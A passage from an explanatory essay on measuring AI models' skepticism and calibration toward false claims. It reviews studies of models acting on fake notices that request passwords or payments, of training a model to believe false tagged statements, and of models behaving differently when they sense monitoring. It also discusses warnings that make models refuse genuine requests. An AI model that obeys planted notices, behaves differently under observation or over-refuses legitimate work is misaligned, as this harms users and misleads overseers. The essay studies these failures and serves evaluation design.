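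Their model scores a population by the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted. At the start, 95% of news is reliable and people accept 60% of it, while 5% is misinformation and they accept 30% of that. The score is therefore 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5. If nobody believed any misinformation, it would rise by only 1.5 points, to 57. Each percentage point increase in acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95 points. Repeating the calculation with other shares of misinformation shows how much the argument depends on the 5% figure.

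| Share of news that is misinformation | Gain if nobody believed any of it | Rise in acceptance of reliable news that would gain as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 10% | 3 points | 3.3 percentage points |
| 25% | 7.5 points | 10 percentage points |

Acerbi and colleagues report from their simulations that at 5% misinformation, a rise of one percentage point would be enough. The formula gives about 1.6 points, which is still a small change compared with eliminating all belief in misinformation.

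The main reply is that misinformation is more common than 5%. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the journalist Brooke Borel puts fake news, narrowly defined, at 1–5% of news consumption. Van der Linden says in the same podcast that misleading health information may make up 20% or 30% of people's feeds. If misinformation's share were 25%, a campaign to build trust in reliable news would have to raise acceptance of that news by ten percentage points to match the effect of eliminating all belief in misinformation. The two estimates measure different things, since the 5% figure covers articles from unreliable outlets and leaves out group chats and people's own posts.

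The score also treats every claim as equally important. Acerbi and colleagues answer that a true claim could counter each dangerous falsehood, so accepting the truth would help as much as accepting the falsehood would harm. But this works only if the person who sees the falsehood also sees the correction.

An assistant sees more false claims in some settings than in others, so using the same warning in every conversation will help in some and do harm in others.

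### Briefing a model on persuasion tactics

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tried to tell a model what to look for, instead of only warning it to be careful. The paper used a language model to help sort the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them false or misleading, into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories often came with invented information and appeals to fear.

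The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a briefing on these patterns and a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses a persuasion tactic. The model then rated how believable 280 claims were from 1 to 7, answering as 50 simulated American adults. All the claims concerned events after its training cutoff. The 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o wrote the 240 false ones.

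| What GPT-4o-mini received | Average rating of true claims minus false claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| A prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| The reminder alone | 1.00 |
| The tactics alone | 1.61 |
| The tactics and the reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. AUC rose from 0.68 to about 0.81, so the model became better at telling the claims apart, not just more skeptical. This improvement came from the tactics. Adding the reminder to the tactics moved the ratings further apart but left AUC about the same.

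The reminder mattered much more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested it on claims for which it reported having no factual basis, and the gap was 0.88 with no briefing. With the tactics alone it fell to 0.44, because the average rating of true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82 while that of false claims did not fall. This was worse than indiscriminate skepticism, since only the true claims lost support. True news also quotes authorities and describes frightening events, and the model may have counted this against it. With the reminder added, the gap widened to 1.96. (On its own set of such claims, GPT-4o-mini went from 0.28 to 1.66 with the full briefing.)

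These gains may partly reflect style. A language model wrote every false claim, while the true ones came from journalists and officials, so a model could score well by distinguishing persuasive from plain writing. The experiment doesn't show how the briefing would affect a model's judgement of a true report from a frightened patient, or of a fabrication in the dry style of the bixonimania abstract.

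The researchers also gave the same five treatments to 749 American adults, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. People's belief in true claims hardly differed between the treatments, so the briefing did no visible harm. But fewer people finished the experiment if they had to study the tactics (85% compared with 92%), and those who finished may have been more motivated.

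Knowledge of the tactics also helps people who want to deceive. When the model writing the false claims had this knowledge, GPT-4o-mini, without a briefing, rated the claims more believable, at 2.94 on average instead of 2.68. Giving GPT-4o-mini the full briefing more than cancelled out this increase, though that part of the study included no true claims.

### Acting on a notice that the model distrusts

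An assistant that can send messages or make payments can do harm even if it judges a claim correctly. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, and 117 gave wrong information about schedules, places or procedures. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. Then a user asked them to do what the notice required, which they could do with simulated tools.

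All five models often acted on false notices that they had just rated 3 or lower. The table also shows the results with a short warning added.

| Model | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on false notices (no warning → warning) | Acted on genuine notices (no warning → warning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
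| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Whether Gemini acted seems to have depended more on the type of action than on its credibility rating. It refused every false request for a password or payment, but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. Making notices look more like scams lowered their average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

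The user's request also had a large effect. When users just forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by 46%, and correct actions on genuine notices fell by about as much. The models acted on 27% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower, down from 67%. They may have treated a direct request as a sign that the user already trusted the notice.

Acting despite doubt can be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, as with a calendar entry, but is much harder to justify for a payment. Kanaan and colleagues did not distinguish actions that came with a caution to the user from actions that didn't.

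When the models were not asked for the rating, their rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini's rose from 29% to 48%. A test that first asks a model whether it believes a claim may therefore make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

### What the warning changed

The warning reduced Gemini's harmful actions by about three-quarters, but it also cut its correct actions on genuine notices almost in half. By the signal detection formulas, d′ for its actions fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, while c rose from −0.3 to +0.8. Gemini became much less willing to act, but its actions distinguished genuine notices from false ones no better than before. The same calculation shows no gain in d′ for Llama or the two Gemma models, although those figures are rough because the models' rates are so close to 100%.

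The warning improved AUC for the credibility ratings in all five models, but the better ratings did not make the models better at choosing which notices to act on. Qwen, for example, still acted on nearly every notice.

The warning's value depends on how many notices are false. If Gemini handled 1,000 notices, 50 of them false, the warning would prevent about 11 harmful actions but also stop about 390 legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were at least 35 times as bad as leaving a legitimate task undone. That may be true of payments but probably not of most calendar entries.

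The one-line warning about invented medical terms may have had a similar drawback. A more precise warning may not help. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, clearer system prompts made models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at judging when to refuse.

Kanaan and colleagues also tried inoculation, which meant showing the models examples of misleading notices and explaining what was wrong with them. This did not reduce harmful actions more than the plain warning did in any of the five models. In a separate test where models only gave ratings, even an unrelated message made Gemma 2 27B more skeptical. Its average rating fell by 0.30 points for genuine information and by 0.19 for text written by language models. Most of the model-written text was true, so the test is weak evidence about spotting falsehoods, but it shows how easily extra words in a prompt can change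 how skeptical a model is.

### Telling a model how common fakes are

A warning that some claims are fabricated also gives a vague base rate. Laubrock tested how six small models use a precise one. The models read that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI, then judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. By Bayes' rule, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that a text is from an AI by 16.

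After initial training, the models reacted too little, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4 on average. After further training as assistants, five of the six reacted too much, multiplying the odds by between about 40 and more than 50,000. The wording also had a large effect. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the factor for one model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from about 42,000 to about 270.

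The later training made these models' judgements more extreme in general, so the stated base rate explains only part of the change. When the stated base rate had any effect, it usually moved the threshold, and it did not consistently change how well the models told the two kinds of text apart.

Laubrock's task concerned who wrote a text, not whether a claim is true. But if assistants react the same way to base rates for claims, a model told that 20% of the diseases users mention are invented might doubt far more than 20% of them. A developer could check this by measuring how many real diseases the model rejects before and after being told this.

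### Training on both kinds of mistake

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on conversations in which one model tries to change another's answer, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Training a model only to resist persuasion made it bad at accepting good corrections, and training it only to accept persuasion had the opposite drawback. Models trained on both kinds of conversation did best overall.

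Kanaan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. As before, the models rated each message first.

| Model | Acted on genuine requests | Acted on real attacks | d′ | c |
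|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 98% | 78% | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 97% | 27% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 98% | 87% | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after training | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Unlike the warning, this training made the models better at telling genuine notices from attacks, as well as moving their threshold for acting. Llama gained a lot of protection and lost almost no useful work, while Gemma lost more. When Kanaan and colleagues trained the same models only on genuine notices, both acted on more than 97% of the attacks, because the one-sided examples had taught them to follow any notice.

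The protection was weaker when nobody asked the models for a rating first. Without that step, Llama acted on 71% of the attacks after training, compared with 92% before, and the result varied a lot between training runs. The attacks in the test also involved the same tools as the training examples, so a model that has learned to distrust certain requests for passwords may be no better at judging claims about an unfamiliar disease.

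Laubrock found that adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to a small model's training data made it better at telling human writing from AI writing in newspapers and textbook summaries. On short chat messages, the same training reversed its judgements, so it rated human messages as more like AI writing than actual AI messages. Features that mark AI text in the news can mark human text in a chat. Training a model to recognise fabrications could similarly lead it to reject real rare diseases with strange names.

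### Training a model to believe what it is told

Training can also make a model less skeptical. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe any statement placed between special tags in its prompt, so that they could test how it behaves when it holds a false belief. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on articles and other documents that treated thousands of false statements as true. Before each document, they put the false statement it treated as true, enclosed in the tags.

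On simple questions, the original model answered as if a new false statement were true, without mentioning the prompt as its source, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details and dismissed the real facts as outdated. Training on only the documents had a worse side effect, since the model often asserted false statements even when the tags were absent. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data helped prevent this.

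The model kept most of its original ability to tell real things from invented ones, even though it believed the tagged statements. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking it whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real. The fictional ones included famous fictions such as Hogwarts and new inventions such as a mineral called orrenite. The older method, which trains a separate model to believe each false statement, damaged this ability much more. A model can therefore learn to trust one source strongly while still doubting other claims, so a developer might be able to train different levels of trust for a hospital's database and an anonymous web page.

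The training worked least well on statements about events after the model's training cutoff. The model often used these statements but attributed them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the statements as its own knowledge. But naming the source is a good habit for an assistant that can't check a claim.

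## How can an assistant's calibration be measured?

An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely are true. Measuring this requires both true and false claims. Several well-known tests contain only false ones, so a model can get a perfect score on them by rejecting everything.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The conference's reviewers had rated the methods of 641 papers as strong and 458 as weak. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the weak proposals and accepted 75% of the strong ones. When the researchers told it to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099. On a test made only of the weak proposals, its score would have risen from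 65% to 100%.

Across the 12 models, the strict prompt reduced acceptance of weak proposals from 74% to 20% and acceptance of strong ones from 92% to 36%. By the signal detection formulas, d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, so the models became more skeptical but no better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. The labels are imperfect because the reviewers who assigned them had seen the papers' results and the models had not, but that was equally true under both prompts.

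Even a score that uses both kinds of item can rise while a model gets worse at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.6's macro F1, which averages performance on the strong and weak proposals, rose from 60 to 69, but its d′ fell from about 1.3 to 1.0. The score rose because the model's threshold moved from very lenient to nearly neutral.

### Tests with only false items

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a paragraph in a board resolution. Three AI judges decide whether each answer clearly challenged the question, partly challenged it or accepted it. Scores on Arena's page range from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place, and the top models have since reached about 95%.

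BullshitBench has no legitimate questions, so a program that always replied "That question makes no sense" would score 100% and beat all the leading models. Those models may be much more discerning than the program, but the benchmark can't measure the difference.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique, examined 8,000 answers and found that the score combines whether a model notices nonsense with the style of its reply. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term", then built a scoring system for it, and all three judges gave the answer zero. About 6% of the answers that counted as accepting the nonsense had explicitly flagged it. Gemini's zero is defensible, as the critique accepts, because the user still gets a method for measuring something that doesn't exist.

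The critique also found that longer answers tended to lose points, because the judges consider whether the help outweighs the objection. This may partly explain why many models did worse on BullshitBench when they reasoned for longer. The critique proposes seven changes to the test but does not propose adding legitimate questions.

A fairer test would include legitimate questions that sound as odd as the fabricated ones, and a model would lose points for calling them nonsense. For example, property lawyers discuss the "fertile octogenarian", a problem that arises from assuming that a woman of 80 could still have a child. Physicists draw "penguin diagrams", and maple syrup urine disease is a real disorder.

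Another remedy is to require the model to give a reason. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics test, includes problems that can't be solved as written. A model gets credit on these only if it identifies the problem as faulty, and a bare refusal gets no credit. This works less well for an invented disease, because the only honest answer is often that the model has no record of the name.

Safety researchers already test assistants on both safe and unsafe requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists tests, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, that score answers to the two kinds of request separately.

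### Tests with ordinary true items

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested whether models notice faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations. In one example, a user wants breakfast at a restaurant on a Sunday, and the model can see that the restaurant opens at 7:00. The user asks whether it will be open in the sound version of the request, but in the faulty version writes "Since they are closed on Sundays" and asks for somewhere else.

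On 400 such pairs, 11 models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and caught 2,176 of 4,400 faulty ones (49%). Their d′ was about 2.5 and their c about −1.3, which is very lenient. With the same discrimination and a neutral threshold, they would catch about 90% of the faulty requests and wrongly criticise about 10% of the sound ones. This estimate is rough because it combines different models and different kinds of fault. In the full test, the models caught 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information but only 10% of those that were too vague to answer properly.

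Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, ran a similar test with pictures, asking 20 models ten questions about each of 1,080 images. The first three questions described an object correctly, and the other seven repeated one mistake, such as calling a train a bus. The models wrongly corrected about 1% of the true descriptions. They corrected 56% of the mistakes about what an object was, 41% of those about features such as colour, and 15% of those about location.

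These low rates of false criticism are encouraging, but the true items were easy because each was ordinary and the model could check it against the data or the picture. True claims that look implausible and can't be checked are much harder to judge, and Zhang and Stadie's models rejected 46% of genuine news passages from after their training. FPCO-Dialog also always put the true descriptions first, so it can't show whether a model starts to doubt a user's true statements after catching one mistake.

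### Four groups of items

A fuller test would have four groups of items. The table uses diseases as an example and gives invented acceptance rates for two imaginary models.

| Group | Example | Suspicious model accepts | Discerning model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and true | Asthma | 99% | 99% |
| Rare or new, and true | VEXAS syndrome | 15% | 75% |
| Plausible but invented | Bixonimania, before its exposure | 10% | 20% |
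| Obviously invented | A rash that affects only the patient's shadow | 0% | 0% |

If a tester used only the two invented groups, in equal numbers, the suspicious model would score 95% and the discerning model 90%. Adding asthma and other familiar diseases would not change the order, because both models accept almost all of them. The suspicious model's weakness shows in the second group, where it rejects 85% of the real but unfamiliar diseases. Its d′ for separating the two middle groups is about 0.25, compared with 1.5 for the discerning model.

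Each group should be fairly large. If a model accepts 90 of 100 items, its true acceptance rate could easily be from 83% to 94%.

The second group combines two kinds of item that the tester should count separately. A model may have learned about a rare disease named before its training cutoff, so it is fair to expect the model to recognise it. It can't have learned about a disease named after the cutoff, so the best answer is "I have no record of this", as it is for a convincing invented disease. The tester should therefore record acceptance, denial and "no record" as three different outcomes.

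### Finding true items that the model cannot know

To choose such items, a tester needs to know when the model's knowledge ends, and the developer's stated cutoff can be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses 1,713 questions about unpredictable events to find the date when a model's answers suddenly get worse. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's knowledge fell sharply after September 2023. The model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge fell in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024.

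A sharp fall doesn't prove that the model learned nothing later, so the safest items date from after its release. Even then, it is certain that the model hasn't seen them only if the developer can't quietly update it, as with a model that people have downloaded.

A test could take new diseases from recent additions to Orphanet, and other items from recent news or newly published findings. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes its items from each month's news. Its November 2025 set has 4,392 claims based on 737 events, about a third each real, fake and ambiguous. One language model wrote all the claims, and people checked them against the evidence. Using one model for every claim avoids a weakness of several earlier experiments, in which a language model wrote only the false items and its style could have given them away.

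### Matching and checking the invented items

Each invented item should resemble a true one in subject, length, type of name and apparent source. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biology requests, uses 47 sets of three prompts that describe the same task and differ only in how dangerous the biological target is. Its designers also checked that no technical keyword appeared in only one risk group.

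Editing can also leave traces. *What Proves You Wrong (2026)* plants a subtle flaw in a research proposal and compares the result with a version given a harmless edit in the same style. A tester could similarly have one writer rewrite both the real and the invented disease descriptions.

*JudgeSense* (2026) recommends reporting the test score of a baseline that uses no knowledge of the subject before reporting models' scores. For example, a simple program could guess whether a disease is real or invented from the length of its name. If the program is right 70% of the time, a model might be using the same clue.

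A tester can't prove that a disease doesn't exist, but can search for its name and variants in medical catalogues and research databases, in several languages, and then ask a specialist. Searching only for the exact name is not enough, as PhantomBench's "levamisole dermatitis" showed. If five of 100 supposedly invented diseases are real, a model that judges every disease correctly will appear to accept 5% of the fabrications and will score worse than a model that rejects everything.

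Such errors can change rankings. Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular school mathematics test, were faulty. After corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

Correct labels also go out of date. A company may launch a product with a name that a tester invented. If testers publish an invented disease name, a later model may also learn from the web that it is fake. Testers should keep some items private, date every label and repeat the search before each use.

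### Adding evidence in steps

So far the test measures how a model reacts to a claim presented without evidence. To see how the model handles evidence, the tester can present the same claim in separate conversations with no support, weak support, strong support and independent support. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in the model's confidence if the tester states how reliable each source is.

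Suppose a model gives an unfamiliar disease a 10% chance of being real. A blog mentions 60% of real new diseases and 20% of invented ones, so a mention has a likelihood ratio of 3. A medical register lists 50% of the real ones and 1% of the invented ones, so a listing has a likelihood ratio of 50. The last column shows an imaginary model's answers.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Model's answer |
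|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 10% |
| Blog post | 3 | 25% | 60% |
| Register entry | 50 | 85% | 70% |
| Register entry and a copy of it | 50 | 85% | 90% |
| Entries in two independent registers | 2,500 | 99.6% | 92% |

This model gives the blog post too much weight, treating its likelihood ratio as 13.5, and the register entry too little, treating its ratio as 21. It also gives a copy almost as much weight as a second register. A single accuracy figure would not show any of these mistakes.

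Dong and colleagues asked models whether to use various tools, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and used a rule to calculate how much each tool would help. The models were no more likely to approve a tool that helped a lot than one that helped a little. They responded to the direction of the evidence but not to its strength, and they may do the same when judging claims.

Real evidence rarely comes with a known likelihood ratio, but a tester can estimate one by counting how often similar evidence accompanies true and invented items. *LiveFact* also uses real evidence, and gives models the evidence available three days before an event, on the day, and three days after. People label a claim "ambiguous" if the evidence so far can't settle it. Of the 4,392 claims, 3,698 had that label three days before the events and 1,489 had it three days after.

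Xu and colleagues found that capable models often recognised when the early evidence was insufficient. But a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have been right about 84% of the time on the earliest evidence, so accuracy at that stage can't distinguish good judgement from constant doubt. Xu and colleagues also report macro F1, on which that model would score only about 0.30 out of 1.

### AUC, the Brier score and calibration curves

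If a model gives each claim a probability, three measures describe different parts of its judgement. Suppose a model rates three true claims and two false ones, and a second, more skeptical model gives each claim half that probability.

| Claim | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 45% |
| True | 70% | 35% |
| True | 40% | 20% |
| False | 60% | 30% |
| False | 20% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
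| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.29 |

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one true and one false claim, in which the model rates the true claim higher. The first model does so in five of the six pairs, all except the one where the true claim is rated 40% and the false one 60%. The second model has the same AUC because halving the ratings doesn't change their order, so AUC can't detect indiscriminate skepticism.

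The Brier score can distinguish the two models because it depends on how far each rating is from the truth. The first model's errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and its score is the average of their squares, 0.17. The second model's score of 0.29 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

A calibration curve shows where the ratings go wrong. To make one, the tester groups claims by the probability the model gave them and finds the share of each group that was true.

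| Model's rating | Number of claims | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 75% |
| 90% | 100 | 97% |

A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal of the graph. This model's points lie above it, so the model is too skeptical at every confidence level, most of all in the middle.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If half the claims are true, a model that gives every claim a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an AUC of 0.5.

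### The mix of items

A test with equal numbers of real and invented diseases is efficient, but users may mention very few invented ones. Before a warning, the imaginary model accepted 90% of real diseases and 40% of invented ones. If 1% of the unfamiliar diseases users mention are invented, then out of 10,000 the model would reject 990 real ones and 60 invented ones, so only 5.7% of its rejections would be right.

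After the warning, the assistant accepts 60% of real terms and 10% of invented ones. It rejects 3,960 real terms and 90 invented ones, so only 2.2% of its rejections are correct.

| Share of terms that are invented | Correct rejections, before the warning | Correct rejections, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 86% | 69% |

In return, the terms the warned model accepts are slightly more likely to be real. When 1% of terms are invented, about 0.2% of the terms it accepts are fabrications, compared with 0.4% before the warning.

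The share of invented terms in a test also affects calibration. Suppose a model correctly gives a term a 10% chance of being real in a test where half the terms are invented. If only 1% of terms in ordinary use are invented, the same term has a 92% chance of being real there. A developer who calibrated the model on the balanced test without adjusting for this difference would make it far too skeptical in ordinary use.

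AUC and d′ don't depend on how many items are in each group, but they do depend on how difficult the items are, as does the criterion, c. Replacing plausible inventions with obvious ones would raise c without any change in the model, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing c across tests. A developer should publish the rates for each group separately and use a sample of real conversations to estimate the proportion of items in each group.

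### Wording, judges and test conditions

A question's wording can make a model look more skeptical than it is. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Four had seemed cautious mainly because they were biased toward answering "No". Someone testing a model on diseases could likewise ask both "Is this disease real?" and "Is this disease made up?"

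The wording of a question can also hide facts that a model has learned. In *В Google выяснили, почему умные нейросети «тупят» на простых вопросах*, a Russian news report on work at Google, Darth Sahara (2026) writes that models have learned 95–98% of facts but can't retrieve up to a third of them. Word order alone can block an answer. A model that fails to recognise a rare disease when a question is worded one way may still have learned about it.

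AI judges make large tests practical, but their errors matter most when the rate being measured is small. In *RPCBench*, the judges agreed with people on 82.6% of the 500 answers that people checked. If judges wrongly marked even 1% of good answers as false criticism, those errors alone would exceed the 0.55% rate the test reported. People should read every answer that a judge marks as a false rejection, and a sample of the others.

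Judges may also decline to answer. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of them. Leaving out the declined items could bias the result, because judges are more likely to decline items on sensitive topics such as medicine.

The judge should score the answer that the user sees, because a model can identify a fault in its reasoning without mentioning it in its answer. *RPCBench* grouped answers by the length of the models' reasoning. At the length where detection peaked, the written reasoning identified the fault in 84% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 63%.

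Asking a model for a probability can change what it does next, as Kanaan and colleagues found with false notices. The tester should therefore collect probability ratings in one set of conversations and observe ordinary behaviour in another. In the second set, the tester could ask the model to summarise a patient's letter or plan a journey, without asking whether any claim in the request is true.

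Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Benchmark.pl's *Badanie* (2026) describes a study in which some models followed rules differently after a signal that someone might be monitoring their answers. Obviously invented items, such as a shadow rash, would be a clear sign of a test, so they should never appear in the same conversation as the other items.

Finally, the tester should run every item both with and without search. The runs without search measure how a model handles its own ignorance, and the runs with search measure how well the whole product finds and weighs evidence. The search results are only valid if the model can't find the test's answers online, which is a risk with BullshitBench because its questions are public. The tester should also plant pages about some of the invented items, since otherwise a model could do well by rejecting whatever it can't find.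 These pages should be on a simulated web so that they don't mislead anyone.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can change from day to day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and some gave inconsistent answers. A single run could make a model look better or worse than it usually is, so the tester should repeat each item and report how often the verdict changes.
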